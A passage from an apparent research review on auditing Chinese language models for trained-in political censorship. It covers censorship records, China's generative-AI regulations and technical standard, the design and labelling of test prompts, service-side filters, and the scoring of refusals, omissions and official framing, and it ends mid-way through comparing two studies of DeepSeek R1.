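The more serious problem is selection, because an order is leaked only if somebody with access to it thinks it is worth the risk. Routine orders may seldom be leaked, and a few newsrooms that leak often could supply a large share of the archive. The authorities may also issue few orders on subjects that every editor already knows to avoid. If so, the archive would under-represent the most settled taboos, which are also the ones a developer is most likely to train into a model.

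The collection of deleted articles shows that censors sometimes remove articles on a subject, but not whether they remove 5% or 95% of them, because it does not include the articles that survived. King, Pan and Roberts could calculate deletion rates because they had also saved the surviving posts. The collection also does not show which passage in an article led censors to delete it.

In 2009 China Digital Times published Baidu's internal guidelines for identifying forbidden content, along with lists of keywords and web addresses. An employee of Baidu, the search company that later built the Ernie models, had leaked them. The keywords included "demonstration" and a phrase about the use of force to suppress people, but also "AIDS" and "land". Land seizures have caused many protests in China, which may be why "land" was on the list.

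Many directives restrict how a subject is covered without banning it. They may tell editors to use only the report from Xinhua, the state news agency, to keep a story off the front page or to close the comments. Tai found that such orders had become more common over time. Party officials call the broader aim "public opinion guidance", a phrase that China Media Project traces to the 1989 crackdown. An auditor who used directives only as a list of banned topics would mark a model's answer as unrestricted even when it repeated the official version of events.

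The archive may also be covering less and less of what the organisations that matter for AI do. China Media Project reports that the main responsibility for controlling breaking news has moved over the past decade from the Party's propaganda department to the internet regulator. Journalists see the orders that reach newsrooms, but they are less likely to see what the regulator tells a company that trains language models.

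### Why orders expire

In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, protested about the official response to a bullying case, and police beat some of them. Weibo soon blocked searches about the incident. China Media Project also found that several chatbots on their companies' own websites refused to answer questions about the Jiangyou police or withdrew their answers.

The authorities have a strong reason to control a story like this while crowds may still form, but less reason once people have gone home. A block on "Jiangyou police" also obstructs people with routine matters, such as reporting a lost wallet. Companies can then drop the rule without telling anyone. In April 2015, for example, YY added the names of Chinese Christian songs to one of its lists, perhaps because of a controversy over the demolition of churches, and removed them a week later. Even when a leaked directive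 records the day a restriction began, there may be no record of when it ended.

The start dates are unreliable too. When Crandall and colleagues compared updates to the chat programs' lists with the news, some keywords appeared within a day of an event and others weeks or months later. Some events that clearly worried the government never appeared in the lists. A keyword can also be missing for technical reasons. In September 2012, Sina UC cut four of its five lists to a single word each, which practically ended its filtering of messages in the program. The company might have moved the filter to its servers, where the researchers could not see it.

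A short-lived censorship order is almost useless for testing a downloaded model. China Media Project notes that such a model contains no information about events after its training, so one that can't answer questions about the events in Jiangyou may have been trained before they happened.

### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures, which came into force on 15 August 2023, were among the first rules in the world to cover generative AI. Two of their articles are the most relevant here.

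Besides the bans on subversion and on harming the nation's image, Article 4 prohibits content that endangers national security, incites separatism or undermines social stability. A 2010 government policy paper, which Knockel and colleagues quote, already prohibited "subverting state power", "damaging state honor and interests" and "disrupting social order and stability" online. This similarity is a reason to expect the older platform records to remain relevant to AI, at least for broad categories of content.

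Article 17 determines which companies the regulator examines in advance. As Pan and Xu quote it, a service needs a security assessment and must file its algorithm if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This criterion does not determine which answers are forbidden, although its wording resembles the collective-action theory. A company that offers a chatbot to the public therefore has to satisfy all of Article 4.

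Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed filing in 2024. By November 2025 the total was 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). Under Article 21, companies that break the rules face penalties under China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

### The technical standard

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, described how the regulator will judge a company's model at filing in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). The document states that it supports the Interim Measures and that companies should submit an assessment based on it when they file. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of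 China, took effect on 1 November 2025. CEIAS still treated the successor as the current standard in July 2026.

Both versions list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, including subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information";
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age;
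- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services, such as medical advice.

The company then has to build its own keyword library and three banks of test questions. The figures below are the same in both versions.

| Material | Minimum size | Minimum spread | Updated | Pass mark |
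|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each core-values risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each other risk | Monthly | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | Monthly | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 20 for each required subject | No interval set | At most 5% refused |

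The last row discourages developers from refusing every doubtful question, which they would otherwise have an obvious reason to do. Under the standard, a model should refuse only questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. The test questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. In a bank of the minimum size, at least 180 of the 500 questions come from the nine subjects about China, so a model that refused all of those would fail.

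But the company can probably pass this part easily. CEIAS points out that the questions are not public and that companies most likely write them themselves. A company could write history questions about the Great Wall and the Tang dynasty, and its model could then pass while refusing many reasonable questions about the twentieth century.

The pass mark for refusals also allows a model to answer a sizable share of political questions. Suppose a company's 500 questions include only the minimum of 20 on each of three risks (subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism), or 60 in total. The assessor draws at least 300 questions at random, and a draw of 300 would include about 36 of these 60. The model may fail to refuse up to 15 of the 300. If it refused everything else, it could answer about 40% of the political questions and still pass. A model that sometimes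 answers questions about separatism may therefore still meet the standard.

For an auditor of open models, the 2025 standard's definition of "model-generated content" is more important than the numbers. The standard defines it as the model's direct output before any other processing. The 90% requirement applies to this output, so a company cannot meet it just by putting a filter in front of the user. The standard suggests that companies use the test questions to improve the model and fine-tune it on examples that people have labelled for safety. These measures change the weights, so they are a plausible source of a trained-in policy.

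The standard also affects what a model learns in training. The 2024 version prohibited companies from training on information that Chinese law requires them to block. The 2025 version drops that sentence but still requires companies to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and to filter the sources they keep. A company that followed these rules strictly would produce a model that lacked information about some restricted events and so could not be withholding it.

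Many descriptions make the figures sound more clearly binding than they are. China Media Project says companies must submit at least 10,000 keywords when they file, and CEIAS says the standards are "not merely advisory". But the 2024 document uses "should", its word for recommendations, for the sizes of the keyword library and question banks, and "shall" for the pass marks. The 2025 version puts the sizes and the refusal rates in an appendix "for reference" and only the 90% requirement in the main text. The letters GB/T also denote a recommended national standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts while companies are competing so fiercely.

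Still, a company that needs approval has good reason to follow the method its assessor is likely to use. Large developers also know the standard well, since Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 version.

### The leaked training data

The regulator and the companies keep the keyword libraries and question banks secret, so outsiders know how long the lists must be but not what is on them. A partial view of similar material came in March 2025, when TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found an unsecured database containing about 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to flag sensitive content. The newest entries dated from December 2024. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police extorting business owners, and material on Taiwan and the military.

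Each entry is a piece of text for the system to judge, which gives far more context than a keyword. The data are also much newer than the lists from chat programs. But the system seems to have been meant to monitor what people write, so the data do not show how a chatbot should answer a question. A flag also does not necessarily lead to deletion. An official might look for complaints about corrupt police to suppress the complaints, or to learn which police are corrupt. The database was on a Baidu server, but this does not prove that Baidu built it.

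### Comparing the records

The table ranks the records by how closely they describe what the developer of a language model has to do.

| Closeness | Record | Detail | Coverage | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical standard | Exact numbers, but no named events or people | Public AI services of every kind | 2024 and 2025, still in force |
| 2 | Interim Measures | Broad categories only | Public AI services of every kind | 2023, still in force |
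| 3 | Leaked training data | High: full texts | One monitoring system with an unknown owner | Up to December 2024 |
| 4 | Keyword lists | High: exact words and combinations | Particular apps, with many non-political entries | Mostly 2011 to 2023 |
| 5 | Leaked directives | High: names the event and sometimes the desired slant | Only what people leak | Continuous, but single orders expire quickly |
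| 6 | Deletion data | Medium: full posts, but researchers must infer the rule | Many websites, but only posts that got past the filters | Mostly 2011 to 2013 |

The two records that bind AI companies are the least specific, so an auditor writing a question about a particular person or event has to take the subject from the records further down the table. Those records sometimes contradict each other, most clearly on criticism of the government.

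Knockel and colleagues present their lists as evidence against the theory that censors tolerate criticism. All four video platforms blocked the names of Party officials, and the lists also included an insulting term for the Communists and a line from a poem mocking the government for cleaning Beijing's air only when foreign leaders visited. The names are weak evidence because a filter that blocks "Xi Jinping" also blocks praise of him, but the insult and the poem are stronger evidence.

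Xi Jinping's 2013 visit to a steamed-bun restaurant appears in both kinds of record. King, Pan and Roberts found that censors deleted critical posts about the visit at nearly the same rate as supportive ones. Yet the keywords from the video platforms in 2015 included "Steamed Bun Xi", a nickname from that visit.

Both findings can be correct. If a filter blocks posts containing the nickname before publication, human censors have nothing to delete, so the deletion data would not show the blocking. The companies may also have become stricter between 2013 and 2015, or may have objected to the mocking name more than to complaints about corruption.

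Suppose an auditor asks a model why people call Xi "Steamed Bun". The keyword lists predict a refusal, while the deletion data predict an answer. The technical standard could support either prediction, because it prohibits harm to the national image but also requires models to answer questions about China's image and political system. A cautious developer would probably train the model to refuse, but the auditor would have to guess how cautious the company is.

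## Turning censorship records into labelled test questions

A censorship record becomes a test when every question carries a label that predicts, before anyone runs the model, whether the model will restrict it. An auditor can build such a test in seven steps:

1. Choose a record, and note its date and the services it covers.
2. Decide whether each label applies to a topic, a viewpoint or a type of request.
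3. Write restricted questions, and match each one with a similar question that should be unrestricted.
4. Translate both sets.
5. Fix the version of the model and the way of reaching it.
6. Ask each question several times.
7. Score the answers.

### What a label applies to

Keyword lists mostly support labels for topics, while leaked directives often support labels for viewpoints, because many of them prescribe how to cover a subject. Censorship records contain little about types of request, such as drafting a leaflet, so an auditor has to extrapolate labels for those from the studies of deleted posts.

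The matching question depends on the kind of label. The auditor tests a topic by changing the subject but keeping the wording, a viewpoint by changing the slant but keeping the subject, and a type of request by changing only the task, for example from organising a petition to summarising the policy it opposes. Liu and colleagues use another kind of match to test whether the country matters. Their Chinese and Canadian versions of a request for help with a petition differ only in the names of the cities and the government.

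Harmless questions can also reveal restrictions that nobody predicted. Pan and Xu once asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### Pan and Xu's 145 prompts

Pan and Xu's set is a useful model because they published every prompt with its source and label. They wrote the prompts in Chinese in June 2023, translated them into English themselves, and drew the subjects from three kinds of record:

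- 74 come from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked one by one, before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015;
- 57 come from Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022;
- 14 come from the events that King, Pan and Roberts had identified as censored on social media.

Some of these sources are better evidence of a restriction than others. Blocking a Wikipedia page is a direct act of censorship, although the censors may have objected to Wikipedia's account rather than to the subject. The social media events are also direct evidence, but they date from 2011 to 2013, and some are so obscure that a model may never have learned about them. Human Rights Watch's reports are less direct evidence because they document abuses, and can include subjects that were never censored. The 57 subjects they cover include China's laws on charity and domestic violence.

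Almost all the prompts have the form "Please tell me about" followed by a name or an event. This keeps the wording constant but limits the test to one type of request. The set has no requests to draft, translate, criticise or organise anything. Some prompts also describe their subject in a way that could provoke a refusal. One prompt describes Ai Weiwei as a "pro-democracy activist", and Pan and Xu acknowledge that calling him an artist might have produced different answers.

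For comparison, Pan and Xu marked 30 of the 145 prompts as less sensitive. These cover subjects that the government publicises or allows people to discuss, so censors suppress only particular views of them. They include top leaders, several laws, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Pan and Xu excluded dissidents and repressive events from this group. They chose the 30 using their own judgement, then searched for each subject on Baidu, which censors its results. If Baidu returned information about a subject, people in China could evidently read something about it.

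The Baidu search is the best part of the procedure because anyone can repeat it and it doesn't depend on how the tested models behave. But it shows only that some information is available, and Pan and Xu give no threshold for how much is enough. They also describe using it only to confirm the less sensitive subjects, so we don't know how many of the other 115 would have passed. The search is also somewhat circular, because Baidu makes Ernie Bot, one of the models they tested.

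### Problems with the labels

The less sensitive prompts come from the same records as the sensitive ones. Twenty are subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages and ten are from Human Rights Watch. The government blocked the Wikipedia pages of both Xi Jinping and Falun Gong, so based on the record alone, they should have the same label. Pan and Xu label Xi less sensitive and Falun Gong sensitive. That is a reasonable judgement, but it means the labels depend partly on their expertise and not only on the documented rule.

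The judgement can also be wrong for a particular company. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked DeepSeek's chatbot "Who is the leader of China?" (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*). The service usually blocked the answer, apparently because it contained Xi's name. State media publish his name every day, but a company may prefer that its chatbot never discuss him.

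Other labels are debatable. The Great Chinese Famine is labelled less sensitive, but the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it, is labelled sensitive. Among Taiwan's parties, the Democratic Progressive Party is labelled less sensitive and the Kuomintang sensitive, although Beijing is far more hostile to the Democratic Progressive Party.

The labels are also unevenly distributed across topics. None of the 23 prompts on ethnic issues or the 12 on democratic movements is labelled less sensitive, but 12 of the 17 on Chinese leaders and policies are. Comparing the less sensitive prompts with the rest therefore partly means comparing politicians' biographies with Xinjiang. The test could not distinguish a model that refuses to discuss Xinjiang at all, including its geography, from one with a narrow restriction on the detention camps.

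A few prompts come close to forming matched pairs. One asks about Hong Kong's National Security Law and is labelled less sensitive, while another asks how China has used the law to make arrests and is labelled sensitive. The labels would be much more informative with more pairs like this for every topic.

A second labeller would help too. Two people independently labelled the 200 images in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that answer questions about pictures. They marked an image as highly sensitive if its subject had a record of censorship or suppression, and as less sensitive if it was political but officially acceptable, such as the standard portrait of Mao. But none of the 45 less sensitive images is about Xinjiang, Tibet or democracy movements, so the same gap remains.

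An auditor can reduce these problems by having two people label the questions before seeing the models' answers, dropping any question they label differently, and reporting results separately for each source. If the models' answers match the labels based on blocked Wikipedia pages but not those based on Human Rights Watch subjects, the Human Rights Watch labels may have been a poor guide to censorship.

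### Translation

A faithfully translated question may not be equivalent to the original, because Chinese political terms often imply a position. Where Pan and Xu's English prompt uses "Great Chinese Famine", the Chinese prompt uses the official euphemism, "three years of difficulty". Another English prompt uses "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post in the government's favour, while its Chinese version uses "internet commentators". Two of the prompts that use "Taiwan" in English use "Republic of China" in Chinese.

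If a model answers one version and refuses the other, the language or the term could be the cause. An auditor can separate the two effects by asking with both the official and the unofficial term in each language.

A question's script matters less than its language, at least for filters. Ablove and colleagues wrote each question in English, in the simplified characters used in mainland China and in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. The filters that Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao apply to incoming questions blocked exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts, and a largely different set in English. Qwen's filter blocked two of three English questions about disputed territory, but the service usually answered them in full in Chinese.

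### Filters around the model

Ablove and colleagues' study is the most detailed account of the controls between a Chinese model and its users. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in three written forms, for a total of 240. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked five chatbots each of the 240 questions five times, with web search switched on. The chatbots were Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao.

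Their software opened a new chat for each question and typed it into the browser as a person would. Meanwhile, they intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server so they could compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

The services blocked questions at three stages. An input block stops the question before the service searches the web or writes anything. A search block comes during or after the web search, but before the user receives any of the answer. An output block removes an answer that the model has started or finished writing. In an example from their slides, Ablove and colleagues ask about mass surveillance in China. The service finds pages from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, and the model begins to describe surveillance cameras and arbitrary detention in Xinjiang before a content warning replaces the text.

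All five services used input and output blocks, and Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also used search blocks. The services differed greatly in how much they blocked.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output |
| Kimi | 117 | Output |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output |
| Qwen | 62 | Input |
| Doubao | 14 | Input |

Apart from Baidu-Chat, which used an input block only once, the services applied input blocks to the same questions in all five runs. Output blocks varied much more because they depend on what the model writes in each run. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it blocked the answer all five times in only 29 of these.

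A user often can't tell a block from a refusal by the model. DeepSeek's website shows no warning when it blocks a question, and Doubao's blocking message looks like an ordinary reply. Baidu-Chat sometimes sent the browser a complete answer but displayed only the first part, occasionally just a word or two. An auditor who scored only the displayed text would wrongly conclude that the model had left out important facts.

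The block rate also partly reflects the use of web search. The service blocked 74% of answers at the output stage when DeepSeek completed a search, compared with 12% when it skipped the search. The retrieved pages may have brought forbidden material into the answers, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly for questions about sensitive subjects.

### Why the weights need their own test

To measure a trained-in policy, an auditor has to run the model's weights outside the company's service, which may filter questions and answers. Filtering can make a model look more restricted than it is, as when Qwen's service deleted a correct answer naming Xi Jinping as China's leader. It can also hide a trained-in policy by blocking questions before they reach the model.

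Using a company's programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to the model, does not solve this, because an API can have filters too. Pan and Xu used APIs, and note that their results may differ from what app users see. Alibaba's API returns an inspection error for some questions, and Liu and colleagues counted these errors as refusals. This is sensible for measuring what the service refuses, but it mixes the filter's decisions with the model's.

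There is good evidence that some restrictions are in the models' weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research by Naseh and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek R1's censorship appeared in several languages and passed to models trained on its output. A filter on DeepSeek's servers could not explain the restrictions in those models. Ablove and colleagues also saw refusals that the models themselves had written, for instance when they asked DeepSeek what happened during the Great Leap Forward.

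The auditor should record exactly which weights the test used, not just the product name. Baidu-Chat, for example, started offering DeepSeek's models, so a test of "Baidu's chatbot" might not test a Baidu model. The answers can also depend on any standing instructions placed before the question, whether the model reasons before answering, and whether the weights have been compressed. Yang and colleagues switched reasoning off in the two models that had it, so that all nine would answer under similar conditions. The results for those two models may not reflect how people normally use them.

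If a company has not released a model's weights, intercepted traffic is a partial substitute. It can show what the model wrote before an output block removed it, but nothing about the questions the service blocked at the input stage. An auditor of such a model can report what the service restricts, but usually can't say how much of that restriction was trained into the model.

### How many times to ask

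A model can answer the same question differently each time. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed. Four answers mentioned the official explanation or reports of an affair. According to the fifth, he had not been dismissed and the change was a normal rotation of officials. When a model refused a question without any filter, it refused in about three of the five runs on average.

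If a model restricts a question with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of missing the restriction in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a restriction that occurs 20% of the time, the chance of missing it is 33% with five attempts and about 1% with 20. Pan and Xu asked each question in 100 conversations for most models, so they would very probably have seen even a restriction that occurs 5% of the time.

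The attempts should be independent. Pan and Xu put every prompt into each conversation once, in random order. If a model could see the earlier questions, several in a row about Tibet and Tiananmen might have made it more cautious about the next one. Random ordering spreads this effect across the prompts but does not remove it. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each question.

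The auditor also needs to ask different questions about each topic. A hundred answers to one prompt give a precise estimate for that prompt, but they show little about how the model would respond to other questions on the same topic. The auditor also needs to decide in advance when a topic counts as restricted, such as when at least half of the answers to at least two different questions are restricted.

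### Scoring more than refusals

Refusal is the most visible way to restrict an answer, but there are others. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* calls refusal "hard" censorship and evasion "soft" censorship. Using more than these two categories is more useful because identifying each kind of answer requires different evidence.

| Category | Example | What the scorer needs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
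| Refusal | "I can't answer this question" | The answer alone | Ablove and colleagues |
| Deflection | Asked for help with a petition in China, Kimi points to official channels | The request, to judge whether the model helped | Liu and colleagues |
| Omission | An account of internet censorship leaves out the Great Firewall | A list of essential facts | Pan and Xu |
| Official framing | A detention facility becomes a "vocational skills education and training center" | The facts and the official account | Yang and colleagues |
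| Falsehood | Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, is "a Japanese scientist" | The facts | Pan and Xu |

An answer can belong to several categories, so it is better to score each category separately than to choose a single label. Yang and colleagues did this and found that, over four generations of Alibaba's image models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6% of answers while official framing rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. An auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that the models were becoming more open.

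Phrase matching works reasonably well for refusals. Pan and Xu count an answer as a refusal if it is under 100 characters and contains a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", and this rule agrees with human and machine ratings more than 90% of the time. Their phrases include "I do not know", so the rule can count ignorance as refusal. Phrase matching works very poorly for other categories. In Yang and colleagues' data, a phrase-based detector found 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of the answers with official framing. *Refusal Steering* gives an example of a Qwen answer that contains no apology to match, but praises an internet environment driven by "socialist core values" and calls public discourse in China "vibrant".

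Deflection is easy to miss in Chinese. Liu and colleagues found that 23% of Chinese-language answers to their political requests avoided helping fully without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. When they counted these answers as failures to help, the gap in Chinese between requests about China and otherwise identical ones about other countries grew from 18 to 32 percentage points.

Omission has the opposite problem, since ordinary answers often leave things out. Yang and colleagues listed the essential facts for each image and found that 85% of answers omitted or misstated at least one. Models from outside China did so even more often than Chinese ones. A missing fact is therefore weak evidence of a content policy unless similar models without the policy usually include it. Pan and Xu use a stricter test, in which an answer counts as completely inaccurate only if it fails to convey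 the key points. For Gao Yu, the key points are that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

Official framing requires the most judgement, because the government's account is sometimes true. Yang and colleagues therefore count an answer as official framing only if it promotes the government's account against the documented facts, for example by presenting the column of tanks in Beijing in 1989 as a military parade. Such an answer still counts if it also includes some accurate facts.

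Falsehoods are the easiest to check but the hardest to interpret, because a model that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist may never have learned about him. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the model has the information.

### Errors by automated raters

A test with thousands of answers usually relies on other language models to score them. Researchers check these raters against people, often using Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

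κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected if both raters assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. For 96.6% of answers, Liu and colleagues' two AI raters agreed on whether the model had refused. Chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement, so κ is 0.93, close to the maximum of 1.

AI raters are generally good at recognising refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an AI rater matched the human label on 95 of 100 answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) checked its two AI raters on cases chosen to be difficult. Where the two agreed, they matched a human reader 91% of the time, and seven of their eight errors were answers they wrongly counted as refusals.

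Errors can also go the other way, with raters missing refusals. Liu and colleagues' raters disagreed on 13.5% of answers when they had to separate full help, partial help and refusal. Resolving these disagreements changed 133 refusal labels, 116 of them to "refused" because one rater had been too lenient, and raised the overall refusal rate from 42.9% to 45.8%. A high kappa therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors cancel out.

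Official framing is much harder to identify than refusals, even for people. Yang and colleagues had three human experts score 200 answers. The experts' agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.97 for refusals but only 0.39 for official framing. Judged against the experts' majority label, the two AI raters were usually right when they reported official framing (precision of 0.86 and 0.95), but they missed more than half of the cases (recall of 0.44 and 0.46).

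The true rate is roughly the measured rate multiplied by precision and divided by recall. The main rater found official framing in 10.9% of all answers, which would imply a true rate of about 21% if its error rates were the same across all answers. This estimate is rough because the experts often disagreed about the correct label.

Yang and colleagues argue that such errors affect comparisons between models less than they affect the rates themselves. This holds only if the rater makes similar errors for every model. One of their two raters found official framing 3.2 times as often in Chinese models as in the rest, but the other rater found it only 1.6 times as often.

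The choice of rater can also introduce bias. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests AI raters on answers about human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they reported false ones, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's own safety filter also stopped it from rating many of the answers that violated human rights. A rater with restrictions similar to those of the model under test could fail on the answers that matter most. An auditor should therefore have people score a sample in every category and language, and report the rater's errors separately for each.

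### Scoring an audit against the record and the model

The question labels and the scores for the model's answers give an auditor two answer keys, and the auditor can reach different verdicts on the same audit depending on which key they use. The following example is invented.

A censorship record lists 40 topics. Independent testing shows that a model restricts 28 of them and 6 unlisted topics, for a total of 34. An audit done without access to the record or the test results reports 30 topics.

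| | Topics the model restricts | Of these, reported by the audit | Topics the audit reported wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the record** | 28 | 22 | 2 |
| **Not on the record** | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | 34 | 26 | 4 |

The audit reported 24 topics that are on the record: the 22 that the model restricts and 2 that it does not. Its scores are:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Against the record** | 24/30 = 0.80 | 24/40 = 0.60 |
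| **Against behaviour** | 26/30 = 0.87 | 26/34 = 0.76 |

Scoring this audit against the record understates its accuracy. The audit left out 16 listed topics, but the model freely discusses 10 of them, so leaving those out was correct. The audit also reported 6 unlisted topics, which count as false alarms, but 4 of them are real restrictions missing from the record.

The record is useful alongside the behavioural scores because those scores depend on how thoroughly someone tested the model, and nobody can test every possible topic. If the model also restricts 10 topics that are on neither list, the audit's true recall is 26/44, or 0.59. The behavioural key can also share the audit's mistakes. If both use the same AI rater and the rater overlooks official framing, both will miss the same topics and appear to agree. The record doesn't have this problem because it comes from outside the model.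 When the model seems to discuss a listed topic freely, its answers are worth checking by hand.

The record also has a weakness, because an auditor may already know what it contains. Someone who recited the 40 topics without asking the model anything would score 1.00 for both precision and recall against the record. Against the model's behaviour, that person's precision would fall to 0.70 (28/40), but their recall of 0.82 (28/34) would still be higher than the real audit's.

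## Do Chinese models restrict the documented topics?

Chinese models restrict many of the topics in the censorship records, but the rate varies greatly with the company, the choice of topics and what counts as a restricted answer. One model refused only 10% of a set of political prompts, while another gave censored answers to more than 90% of the questions in most of the categories tested. The most useful tests also include models built outside China, because a documented rule explains a model's behaviour well only if models not subject to the rule behave differently.

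### Refusals by nine models

Pan and Xu put their 145 prompts to four Chinese models and five American ones. They tested most of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025. The table shows the results for prompts in Chinese. "Completely inaccurate" means an answer missed the key points. Pan and Xu did not score the Llama models for accuracy because they sometimes answered Chinese prompts in English.

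| Model | Country | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2 (uncensored version) | US | 3% | Not scored |
| GPT-4 | US | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1% | Not scored |
| GPT-4o | US | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 6% |

All four Chinese models refused more often than any of the American ones. But BaiChuan refused six times as often as ChatGLM, whose rate was closer to GPT-3.5's than to any other Chinese model's. Random variation in the answers does not explain these differences. Ernie Bot's refusal rate stayed between 31.7% and 32.0% when Pan and Xu changed its temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

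Pan and Xu labelled 115 of the 145 prompts as sensitive, so a model that refused exactly those would refuse 79% of the prompts. BaiChuan came closest to that rate, and the other three models were far below it. Labels that work for one company's model may therefore fail for another's, even under the same state rules.

The version of ChatGLM in the test came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, so its low refusal rate could mean that the Measures made later models stricter. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM also has academic origins, which might explain the difference just as well, and the result from ChatGLM alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

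Inaccurate answers are weaker evidence of a content policy than refusals, since a model may lack information about the subject. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot gave more inaccurate answers than the American models did, but the rates for BaiChuan and ChatGLM were not significantly different from GPT-3.5's. BaiChuan's rate may be low partly because it refused many questions, which left fewer answers that could be wrong. A few inaccurate answers do look like the result of a policy. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China described him that way and that everyone should obey the law.

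Pan and Xu also treat short answers as a sign of censorship. This measure calls for caution because, in their supplement, ChatGLM's answers averaged 447 characters with refusals removed, which is longer than GPT-4's.

### Which topics the models refused

Pan and Xu rank eight groups of topics by how often the Chinese models refused them. For BaiChuan, the order was:

1. democratic movements, including Tiananmen
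2. ethnic issues, such as Uyghurs and Tibetans
3. protests and independent associations
4. religious issues, such as Falun Gong
5. sovereignty, including Taiwan and Hong Kong
6. freedom of expression
7. tragic historical events
8. Chinese leaders and policies.

The other Chinese models had similar rankings, and all seldom refused the last two groups. The low refusal rate for leaders and policies fits Pan and Xu's labeling of most of those prompts as less sensitive.

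The low refusal rate for historical events does not fit the pattern. All seven prompts in that group come from Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and five of them have the "sensitive" label, including those on the Cultural Revolution and the Great Leap Forward. So for older history, a blocked Wikipedia page was a poor predictor of refusal. Tiananmen, by contrast, appears in several companies' keyword lists as well as among the blocked pages, and it belongs to the group that the models refused most.

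### Two tests from the same archive

Two research groups built tests from China Digital Times' archive of deleted articles, ran them on DeepSeek R1, and got very different results.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used 646 topics, each linked to at least one deleted article. In February and March 2025, they asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. For comparison, they asked about 20 topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the Suez Canal blockage.

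Because R1's reasoning is visible, Qiu and colleagues could check whether the answer left out what the reasoning had discussed. They split each topic into words and calculated a relevance score:

relevance = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

DeepSeek's API returned an error for four topics and an empty reply for eight. Another 72 had a relevance score of zero, meaning the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's words. Overall, 84 of the 646 topics (13%) showed one of these signs of restriction, and none of the comparison topics did. The rates were highest for the legal system, politics and history. Topics about technology and the environment showed no restriction by this measure, although censors had deleted articles about those subjects too.

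The relevance score is crude. An answer that uses only synonyms scores zero, while an answer that recites the official position on Taiwan gets a good score if it contains the word "Taiwan".

Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's response as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers often lacked words that appeared in V3's, such as "government" and "transparency". This is weak evidence of suppression, partly because V3 has restrictions of its own. The words most often missing also included "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which V3 may have used because it was reviewing reasoning rather than answering a question.

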